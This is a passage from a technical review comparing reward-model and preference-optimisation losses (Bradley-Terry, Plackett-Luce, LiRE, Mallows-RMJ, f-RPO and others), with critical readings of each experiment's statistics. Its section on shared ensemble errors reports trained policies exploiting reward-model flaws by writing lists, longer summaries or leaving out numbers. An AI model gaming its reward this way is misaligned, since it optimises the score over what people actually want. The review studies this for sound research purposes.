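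Their ensembles had five members, which differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task with best-of-$n$ selection, a single reward model had an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for the mean of an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the mean of an ensemble with separate pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it might have made the same errors. They therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge, showing it each pair in both orders. The ensembles still beat single models, but further training made the responses worse in more cases when PaLM 2 was the judge.

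Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining scores. The mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. This may be partly because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses instead of 12,500, so they were much less likely to come across a response that one model wildly overrated.

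### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and running five reward models multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three scoring layers to one shared network. In a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the true rewards, this performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other options, including ensembles whose members differ only in small added sets of weights. One study found these more effective than separate scoring layers. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one, or train a reward model with specialised subnetworks. Members that share a network probably share many of its errors, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest this limits how much such ensembles can help with real preferences.

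### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared weaknesses even when they were pretrained separately, and the policies exploited them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers looked like lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers looked like lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward models measured factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. No way of combining the scores prevents this, because all the models in the ensemble reward the same change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the preference data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

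Afrin and Shihab calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

This matters more as the number of candidate responses grows, because picking the highest-scored response favours those whose scores are too high. Suppose each model's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every prompt. When a developer picks the highest-scored of $K$ responses, the ensemble overrates it by at most $\sqrt{2\log K/J_{\text{eff}}}$ on average. For 64 responses, this limit is 2.9 points for a single model, 2.2 for five models with a correlation of 0.5, and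 1.3 for five independent models. The limit assumes that errors follow the same distribution on every response, which may not hold if training has led the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal an error they all share. If five models all overrate lists by 2 points, their scores are identical to those five accurate models would give if lists really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from within the ensemble can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. A variance penalty therefore can't stop a policy from writing too many lists.

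Detecting an error that all the ensemble's members share requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors too. If that measure is a single stronger judge, its random errors look exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a judge not used in training, since two closely related language models could easily make the same mistakes.

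## Experiments on reward models

Experiments are needed to find which loss gives the best scores after a few thousand judgements, because knowing what each loss estimates with unlimited data doesn't answer this. The loss should change while the prompts, responses, labels and network stay the same, but few experiments keep all of these the same. Experiments also differ in whether they measure the order of the scores, the response that the reward model picks, or the policy trained with that model.

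### Bradley-Terry against plain classifiers

The largest comparison tests the argument that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network as a classifier of single responses, and a second classifier made of decision trees. A frozen language model, Gemma 2B, turned each prompt and response into an embedding, so only the small scorers needed training. Each run took less than 30 minutes on one processor core, which made it practical to test every combination of six language models as sources of responses, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, four dataset sizes and five random seeds. The three scorers required 12,960 runs in total.

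Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model to label the pairs and to grade the response that each scorer picked from 500 candidates. At the default noise level, both classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry network at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues then varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry network did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. The paper shows these results only in charts, so the margins are hard to judge.

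The result is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so with enough data the Bradley-Terry fit should have been at least as good as any other. The classifiers' advantage must come from limited data or from the details of training. Sun and colleagues used one default configuration for every run to avoid favouring any method through tuning, but a single configuration can still suit one loss better than another. The main comparison also drew pairs at random, which a plain classifier needs to get the order right.

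The study also varied which responses the annotator compared. The theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and pairs from different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, so an annotator mislabels fewer of them. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly if its standard deviation is 1 and 77.8% if it is 2.

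Sun and colleagues found that training on pairs of responses to different prompts gave better reward models than training on pairs from the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar. When they used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often produced a useless reward model, while pairing across prompts still worked. Pairing across prompts made little difference when they used the best and worst of the ten.

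I would be slow to apply this to human annotators.

It is unclear how a person should judge whether a good poem is better than good tax advice. The simulated annotator compared two raw scores. But if its underlying model was trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, as most reward models are, its scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and comparisons across prompts partly reflect those constants.

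### Ratings against preferences

A developer can also train a reward model to predict ratings instead of using comparisons. Before HelpSteer2-Preference, nobody had published data that allowed a fair test of the two approaches. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 and then state a preference between the same two responses. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories.

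| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

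Regression and the scaled loss, which gives stronger preferences more weight, had almost equal overall scores. With about 3,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 93%, each overall score has a standard error of roughly half a point. Using the same test pairs for all the models makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but a gap of 0.3 points is still little evidence that one loss is better. The differences were larger within individual categories. The plain loss had the highest score on reasoning, which tests whether a model rates correct maths and code above incorrect answers, and the lowest on safety.

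Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result. Starting from the regression model improved all three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The gain comes from more labels and more training as well as a different loss, because the combined model learned from both ratings and preferences. But preferences correlated strongly with differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90), which may be why it matters so little whether a model is trained on one or the other.

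Wang and colleagues also used the same data to train the same base model to read two responses together and name the better one. It scored 90.0, compared with 91.5 for the plain Bradley-Terry model. Training it to write out the annotator's reasons before choosing lowered the score to 88.1. So on matched data, reading the two responses together brought no advantage, at least for a model that answers in words.

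The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama-3-70B models trained on three other datasets, including Anthropic's, got no more than 60% on Chat-Hard, where the task is to tell a good response from a great one. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings got over 80%. A final adjustment to the weights of the combined model raised its overall score to 94.1, which put it first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

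### Whole rankings against their pairs

The efficiency theorem implies that the Plackett-Luce likelihood is more efficient than rank-breaking, but the predicted advantage is small for short lists. Katkuri and colleagues compared the two methods, requesting rankings in the same way for both. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. During training, GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked the images in sets of three to five by how close the robot was to its goal. Each run collected about 728 rankings, used them to train a reward model and used that model to train the robot's policy. The table gives the share of 20 final attempts that succeeded, averaged over five random seeds.

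| Task and list length | Plackett-Luce | Rank-breaking | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 3 | 74% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Drawer, 4 | 86% | 84% | 0.88 |
| Drawer, 5 | 81% | 89% | 0.61 |
| Door, 3 | 40% | 44% | 0.84 |
| Door, 4 | 48% | 52% | 0.84 |
| Door, 5 | 54% | 47% | 0.83 |
| Button, 3 | 22% | 36% | 0.31 |
| Button, 4 | 41% | 45% | 0.85 |
| Button, 5 | 26% | 7% | 0.045 |

Rank-breaking did better in six of the nine comparisons, but the largest gap, on the button task with lists of five, favoured Plackett-Luce. Its p-value of 0.045 would be significant in a single test, but one such result in nine tests is not unusual. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of nine p-values by nine, which gives 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues still present this case as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help, though they advise caution.

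Five seeds are too few to detect much here because the results vary so much from one seed to the next. On the door task with lists of five, the success rates were 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0% for rank-breaking, and 60%, 35%, 15%, 70% and 90% for Plackett-Luce. The averages would have to differ by about 85 points to reach p = 0.05 without a correction. With the correction for nine tests, they would have to differ by more than 100 points, which is impossible. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points would require around 60 seeds on the drawer task and between 130 and 360 on the door task.

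The experiment therefore can't show that the losses are equally good, but it does suggest that other choices matter more than the choice of loss. Asking for a comparison of one pair at a time instead of a ranking gave success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, about as good as either listwise method. In a small test with three seeds and a quarter of the rankings, choosing images from different stages of the task instead of at random raised Plackett-Luce's success rate on the drawer task from 27% to 93%.

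*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) also compared a pairwise and a listwise loss on the same ranked lists, again with simulated robots. The listwise loss was ListNet, which assigns evenly spaced target scores to the ranks and trains the model to match each item's resulting probability of coming first. With 500 judgements, the average success rate over eight tasks was 74.8% for the pairwise loss and 67.0% for ListNet. Nearly all of this gap came from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where the rates were 79% and 18%. Without it, the averages were 74.2% and 74.0%. With 1,000 judgements, the pairwise loss led by an average of about 13 points over all eight tasks and 6 points without the button task.

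### Building lists from ordinary comparisons

LiRE, the main proposal by Choi and colleagues, collects comparisons by inserting each new item into a ranked list by binary search. The usual practice is to draw a fresh pair for each judgement. In LiRE, the annotator first compares the new item with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the new item's place is clear. For each pair, the annotator still only says which item is better or calls them equal. By default, a new list starts after every 100 judgements.

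LiRE covers fewer items than independent pairs do but yields many more labelled pairs. With 500 judgements, independent pairs cover 1,000 items and give 500 labels. LiRE covers about 240 items, here short clips of robot movement, and gives roughly 5,700 labels, most of them implied by the ranking. Deriving labels from the ranking assumes that preferences are transitive. It also turns each mistaken judgement into several wrong labels, as rank-breaking does.

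LiRE also changes the formula for the preference probability. The Bradley-Terry model uses $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, and LiRE drops the exponentials:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2},\qquad r_1,r_2>0$$

This is still a Bradley-Terry model, with $\log r$ as the score. The two versions can predict the same preferences, but the policy receives a different reward. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become rewards of 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the best behaviour stands out more. (The match is not exact for robots, because the reward for a clip is a sum over its time steps.)

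Choi and colleagues give results for two lengths of training. The table shows the average success rate over the eight tasks with 500 judgements.

| Comparisons and formula | 300 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 46% | 75% |
| Ranked lists, linear | 75% | 81% |

After 300 epochs, the linear formula leads the exponential formula by 29 points and appears to be responsible for most of LiRE's success. After 5,000 epochs, the lead is 6 points, so much of the early gap reflected how quickly the reward models learned. The 6-point lead is also uncertain, because the paper gives exactly the same mean and spread for two different tasks in the last cell, which may be a copying error.

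The advantage of ranked lists grew with longer training, from 6 points to 18 with the exponential formula. But if an epoch is one pass over all the labels, the reward model trained on lists also received about 11 times as many updates per epoch. A fairer test would match the number of updates, or train each reward model until its held-out loss stops improving.

In a test with real human judgements, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. With the exponential formula, the policy succeeded 38% of the time with independent pairs and 78% with ranked lists. With the linear formula, the rates were 43% and 91%. The differences are large, but they come from a single annotator who knew the purpose of the study.

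### Narrow scores and weak rewards

The scale of the scores is also central to *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Its reward models scored explanations of why one sentence implies or contradicts another. Each example had five explanations. A person wrote the best one, and templates supplied the other four, which ranged from reasonable but vague to nonsense about penguin migration. The table shows results for the DeBERTa network trained with four losses. Rank correlation measures agreement with the intended order, and the spread ratio is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the target scores.

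| Loss | Rank correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the target scores | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| RankNet (Bradley-Terry on all pairs) | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| ApproxNDCG (a smooth version of a search-ranking metric) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| ListNet | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Bailleux and colleagues conclude that regression compresses scores into a narrow range and that ranking losses prevent this, but the regression result looks more like a training failure. When a model minimises squared error, the spread ratio of its predictions equals their correlation with the targets, because otherwise stretching or shrinking the predictions would lower the error. With a correlation of about 0.5, the spread ratio should therefore also be about 0.5, not 0.09. This version of ListNet has the same ideal scores as regression, up to a constant, so the difference in their results can't come from what the losses estimate.

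The narrow range of scores had a large effect on the policies. Bailleux and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO on three of their reward models. With the regression model, training never converged, and the explanations scored 2.9 out of 5 for quality. They scored 3.2 with a Bradley-Terry model and 4.1 with ListNet. But the KL penalty was set to 0.1, and a weaker one can make up for narrow scores. Retuning it would have shown how much of the problem came from the scale of the scores and how much from their order.

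The test is also easy because four of the five explanations follow fixed templates, which a network can recognise without judging the explanations' quality. In the same study, several larger models ranked the explanations perfectly.

### Order accuracy, calibration and the trained policy

Most of these results measure only how well a model orders responses. RewardBench and best-of-500 selection can't detect poor calibration, because both use only the order of the scores. For example, a regression model can match or beat a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench without predicting preference shares. A gap of 1 between its scores means one point on the rating scale, and it isn't trained to make that gap correspond to 73% of people preferring the higher-rated response, as it would in a Bradley-Terry model.

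Measuring calibration directly requires several independent votes on each pair, or enough single votes to group pairs by predicted probability and compare that probability with the actual share of votes in each group. The spread ratio can't replace this measurement because it compares scores with target grades, not votes. These experiments therefore provide much less evidence about calibration than about order, and they don't show which loss is best calibrated on human preferences.

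Order accuracy is only a rough guide to the policy's quality because it averages over all pairs, while overoptimization depends on errors in the few responses with the highest scores. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models could therefore be almost equally accurate and still often pick different responses.

Choi and colleagues let readers compare reward models and policies side by side, which is rare. For a task in which the robot closes a box, they report the correlation between the learned and true rewards. This correlation reflects the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

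| Reward model | Correlation with true reward | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, linear | 0.74 | 11% |
| Independent pairs, exponential | 0.76 | 10% |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 0.85 | 23% |
| Ranked lists, linear | 0.96 | 52% |
| The true reward itself | 1 | 93% |

Better reward models gave better policies here, but even the policy trained on a reward model with a correlation of 0.96 had little more than half the success of one trained on the true reward. Evidently, small errors that barely change the correlation can greatly affect a policy. However, four reward models on one task are too few to establish a general relationship.

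On other tasks the relationship does not hold. With the button behind a wall, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 56% of the time, and those trained on LiRE's learned reward succeeded 79% of the time. On Katkuri and colleagues' drawer task, policies succeeded 86% of the time with the true reward and 89% with a reward learned by ordinary pairwise training, a difference well within the noise. A correct reward can still be hard to learn from, for instance if it barely distinguishes early progress from none.

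A policy may perform well even if its reward is useless. Earlier work had found that some training methods produce good policies from random or constant rewards on a popular robot benchmark. These methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which was already good. Choi and colleagues built new datasets because of this finding. The KL penalty plays a similar role for language models, so when the penalty is large, a strong reference model can hide the faults of a reward model.

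## Experiments on directly trained language models

Researchers can check how a policy trained with DPO or a listwise variant ranks a fixed set of responses, but most use another language model as a judge to compare the answers the policy writes. This tests the loss under realistic conditions, but the results also depend on the judge, the length of the answers and the amount of tuning.

### Seven losses on lists of eight

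In 2024, Liu and colleagues published an early, broad comparison of LiPO-λ with six other losses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering users in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Every loss used the same lists of eight responses per prompt, and the pairwise losses used all the pairs in each list. The table shows how often each of two judges preferred the policy's answer to the one in the fine-tuning data. The first judge was the 11-billion-parameter preference model that had labelled the lists, and the second was PaLM 2.

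| Loss | Summaries, preference model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, preference model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the grades | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Softmax (ListNet) | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
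| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

DPO on all pairs did as well as the Plackett-Luce loss, or slightly better. LiPO-λ scored highest on every measure. PaLM 2's ratings are more trustworthy than the preference model's, because the preference model was also used to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run. In PaLM 2's ratings, LiPO-λ led DPO by 3.1 points on dialogue but only 1.2 on summaries, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the leads were 1.0 and 1.4 points.

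Human raters preferred LiPO-λ by a wider margin on summaries than on dialogue. Three people judged each set of answers. On summaries, the majority chose LiPO-λ's answer 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. The remaining cases were ties.

These lists had machine-made labels. Liu and colleagues also trained on 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, each with three responses that people had ranked. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

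Longer lists helped most of the losses, but only LiPO-λ improved reliably as the lists grew from two responses to eight.

The poor results in the first two rows may have more to do with the penalty strength than with the losses. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 throughout. With squared error, the ideal implicit reward equals the grade, so the ideal rewards of two responses differ by at most 1. With softmax, grades of 0.9 and 0.1 give an ideal gap of 2.2. With DPO, the ideal gap is infinite, as it is for any unanimous pair. DPO can therefore move the policy much further from the reference model at the same $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ might have helped the other two losses.

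### Ranked choices on an 8-billion-parameter model

Tang and Feng tested their ranked choice methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of about 64,000 prompts, the model wrote five responses and the Skywork reward model ranked them. The ordinary pairwise methods used the best and worst responses for training, while the ranked methods used all five, with either the best one or the best two marked.

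GPT-4.1-mini judged the policies' responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for response length. SimPO, which appears in the table, is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

| Loss | Training data per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 24.8% | 24.4% |
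| DPO | best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| SimPO | best and worst | 44.2% | 38.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | best and worst | 39.3% | 48.7% |
| DPO | all pairs from the top two of five | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Plackett-Luce | top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ | top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% |

Two comparisons isolate the effect of the loss. In the first, DPO and Mallows-RMJ used the same best-and-worst pairs and the same implicit reward. Mallows-RMJ's raw win rate was 8.5 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 1.9 points lower. In the second, which used the top-two rankings, Mallows-RMJ beat Plackett-Luce by 5.3 points on raw win rate and 1.8 points on length-controlled win rate. SimPO uses the same training pairs as DPO but defines the score differently, so comparing the two does not isolate the loss.

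Ordinary DPO differs from the methods in the last two rows in both data and loss, and some of the difference in results comes from the extra responses. DPO is the Plackett-Luce loss for two responses, so moving from DPO to Plackett-Luce trained on the best of five changes only the data. This raised the raw win rate from 40.2% to 48.1% and left the length-controlled rate almost unchanged, at 41.3%. Marking the second-best response as well slightly lowered both rates for Plackett-Luce, but it raised the raw rate for Mallows-RMJ by 1.8 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.8.

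The poor result for DPO on all pairs (33.0%) was probably caused by repetition in training, not by splitting the rankings as such. This version had the same information as the two listwise methods, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment DPO on all pairs matched Plackett-Luce. Here, splitting the rankings multiplied the number of training examples by seven, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. OpenAI's first reward models had overfitted in a similar way. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the loss for a whole list at once.

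### How much of the ranking to use

Tang and Feng varied the number of responses and the number of ranked places for the Mallows-RMJ loss. The last column shows results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems on which GPT-4.1-mini compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Judgement | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
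| Best of three | 40.3% | 50.5% | 36.3% |
| Top two of three | 39.6% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| Best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| Top three of five | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| Top four of five | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Ranking the top two of five responses gave the best AlpacaEval results, ahead of the complete ranking in the last row. On Arena-Hard, ranking the top three did slightly better. The raw AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, which is too large to distinguish the four versions with five responses. The length-controlled figures have much smaller standard errors, but those errors reflect only the choice of test prompts. Retraining the same method with another random seed could easily shift the result.

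Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the lower-ranked responses is harder to judge and therefore noisier. That is plausible when people do the ranking, and a reward model may also give middling responses nearly equal scores.

The longer rankings may also have done worse because the loss gives less weight to the best response as more places are ranked, even if the lower places were accurate. When only the best response is marked, every term compares it with another response. When the top two of five are ranked, the best response is involved in only one comparison, which carries 57% of the total weight. For a complete ranking, that share falls to 40%.

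Mallows-RMJ with top-two rankings matched fully trained DPO with roughly 40% of the prompts. But each of its examples contains five responses instead of two, so by then it had trained on about as many responses as DPO. The training time was also about the same, since a full run takes 3.5 hours with five responses and 1.5 hours with two.

### Longer answers and a different judge

Results on two other models were mixed. All the methods below started from the same instruction-tuned model in each case.

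| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 58.0% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 54.1% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ, top two | 55.6% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 26.3% | 30.1% | 19.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Mallows-RMJ, top two | 29.6% | 37.6% | 16.9% |

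Mallows-RMJ came first on four of the six measures. DPO had the best length-controlled rate on Gemma, and SimPO won on Arena-Hard with Mistral.

On all three models, Mallows-RMJ's raw win rate is higher than its length-controlled rate, while DPO's is lower. The Mallows-RMJ policies therefore probably write longer answers, which language-model judges tend to favour. On Llama, their lead over DPO shrinks from 12.8 points to 0.7 after adjusting for length. On Gemma, a lead of 3.7 points becomes a deficit of 2.4. A clear lead, of 6.3 points, remains only on Mistral. The adjustment also removes some real improvement if the longer answers are better because they contain more useful detail. But when the two measures differ this much, the raw win rate alone is poor evidence that one loss function is better than another.

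Changing the judge had a similar effect. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the Llama policy trained with Mallows-RMJ on top-two rankings led DPO by 37.2% to 32.6%. When Tang and Feng used GPT-5-mini instead, Mallows-RMJ scored 25.8% and DPO 25.9%. Plackett-Luce with the same rankings fell to 24.9%. Mallows-RMJ and SimPO, both trained on single pairs, scored highest under the new judge, at 27.4% and 27.2%, although most of these confidence intervals overlap. On Gemma, Mallows-RMJ stayed ahead of DPO by 1.6 points, again with overlapping intervals.

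Tang and Feng report that their best method beats IPO, the strongest method outside their framework, by 19.5 points on raw AlpacaEval and 4.0 points on the length-controlled version. This headline comparison makes the gains look larger because it excludes DPO and SimPO, which they count as special cases of the framework since both use the Bradley-Terry choice rule. For a developer deciding whether to replace DPO, the more relevant figures are the best method's leads over DPO of 12.8 and 0.7 points. The best method trails SimPO by 2.2 points on the length-controlled version.

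All the training labels came from one reward model, so the experiments include no disagreement between annotators. Tang and Feng suggest that using only the order of responses makes Mallows-RMJ robust to noisy feedback, which may explain its results. The method may well be robust, but testing that explanation would require labels that vary, either from several people or from a simulation with known error rates.

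### Recovering the order of held-out responses

Haldar and colleagues measured how well their models ranked responses, as well as their win rates. They started from base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Five generators of differing ability each answered every prompt, and a Skywork reward model ranked the answers. After removing rankings with ties or narrow gaps, they had 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing. For each test prompt, they ranked the five responses by the policy's average log-probability per token and compared this order with the reward model's. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for two Qwen2.5 models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average for random guessing. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained 1.5B policy's answer to the untrained model's.

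| Loss | Rank correlation, 1.5B | Rank correlation, 7B | Win rate, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −0.043 | 0.439 | |
| DPO | 0.042 | 0.448 | |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.047 | 0.453 | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 0.039 | 0.467 | 58.8% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 0.486 | 81.2% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 0.483 | 70.1% |

The comparison between DPO and Plackett-Luce is fairer here than in Tang and Feng's test because both methods had the same number of updates. Each update used 160 pairs for DPO or 16 lists of five for Plackett-Luce, and a list of five contains ten pairs. Plackett-Luce led by only 0.005 on both models, and by 0.014 on a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model. This fits the small advantage that the efficiency theorem predicts, although that theorem concerns noisy rankings and these labels had no random noise.

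Both versions of f-RPO clearly recovered more of the order, but how much this means depends on how hard the task is. One of the five generators was a much weaker model, and before filtering its answer came last in 80% of the lists. A policy that always recognised the worst answer and ordered the other four at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.5, order 70% of pairs correctly and find the best answer 25% of the time. The 7B policy trained with total variation scored 0.486, 70% and 28%. It may have ranked the answers in some other way, but the overall correlation doesn't show that it learned fine distinctions between good answers.

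The model trained with total variation also found the best answer slightly less often than the untrained model (29%), while the one trained with Plackett-Luce found it 30% of the time. Total variation's result is to be expected, because its optimum leaves the better responses tied.

The win rates varied widely between models, from 55% on Llama 8B to 95% on Llama 3B for total variation. Plackett-Luce reached 69% on Llama 3B but only 49% on Llama 8B, where it failed to beat the untrained model. Beating a model that has never learned to follow instructions is fairly easy, and the win rates are not adjusted for length.

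The form of the loss may also give f-RPO an advantage that has little to do with rankings. DPO and Plackett-Luce use only differences between scores, so a policy can lower those losses by making all the responses less probable, as long as the probabilities of the bad ones fall more. The f-RPO losses also reward making the good responses themselves more probable. On an untuned base model, this probably works partly like ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Adding a fine-tuning stage before every method would show how much of f-RPO's lead remains.

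### Concentrating on the hardest alternatives

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, object to the Plackett-Luce loss for safety training. If a prompt has one safe answer and several harmful ones, the later stages of the loss train the policy to prefer some harmful answers to others. At the start of training, when all five responses in a list have equal scores, the loss pushes the second-ranked response up by 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the first. A loss that uses only the first choice pushes the second-ranked response down by 0.20.

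Their method, hard preference sampling, keeps only that first choice. It also focuses on rejected responses that an external reward model scores highly, since these are the hardest to tell from the best one. To save computation, it samples one rejected response $y_j$ per prompt, with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma r(x,y_j)}$, where $r$ is the external score. They raise $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so the policy trains on easy rejected responses first and hard ones later.

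If that one response stands in for all $n-1$ rejected ones, the loss for a list of $n$ becomes

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+(n-1)e^{s_j}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_1-s_j-\log(n-1)\big)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_j$ are implicit rewards. This is DPO with a margin, which is 4.6 for a list of 100.

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 100 generated responses per prompt. They combined three losses (Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and their own, hard preference sampling) with five definitions of the implicit reward. On Anthropic's dataset, an independent reward model gave all 15 policies nearly the same average score, between 0.424 and 0.432, compared with 0.425 for the starting model. The policies differed much more in the *reward margin*, the gap between the log-probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. With DPO's implicit reward, the margin was −0.8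 for Plackett-Luce, 0.3 for Bradley-Terry and 2.7 for hard preference sampling.

They interpret a larger margin as a lower risk of harmful answers. But their loss has a built-in margin, so it widens this gap by design. The gap is also measured on responses already in the dataset, and a policy can widen the gap between two of those without changing what it normally writes.

Other judges did find an improvement in the answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers from hard preference sampling better than those from Bradley-Terry for 59% of the prompts from Anthropic's dataset, worse for 14% and tied for the rest. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts on a five-point scale, and the averages were 3.93 for hard preference sampling, 3.82 for Bradley-Terry, 3.69 for Plackett-Luce and 3.63 for the starting model. The large gap in Qwen's judgments is hard to reconcile with the equal scores from the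 reward model, and 30 prompts are too few to settle which judge is right.

The saving in computation is more certain. Training took 64 hours, about the same as Bradley-Terry's 63, while Plackett-Luce took 168 because it processes every response.

Zou and colleagues also claim better sample efficiency. They prove that the error in the fitted weights is at most of the order $n/\sqrt m$ for their loss and $n^2/\sqrt m$ for Plackett-Luce, where $n$ is the list length and $m$ is the number of prompts. These are only upper bounds, and the Plackett-Luce bound grows with list length at the same rate as the one that Zhu and colleagues attributed to a loose proof. If rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, discarding the lower places loses information.

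### Tuning each loss separately

Three of these studies used one $\beta$ for all the losses they compared. The same value can keep a model trained with one loss close to the reference model and let a model trained with another move far from it, so a difference in win rates may only show which loss that value suited. Tang and colleagues' six pairwise losses did about equally well once each had its own $\beta$. The title of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) makes the same point about direct methods in general.

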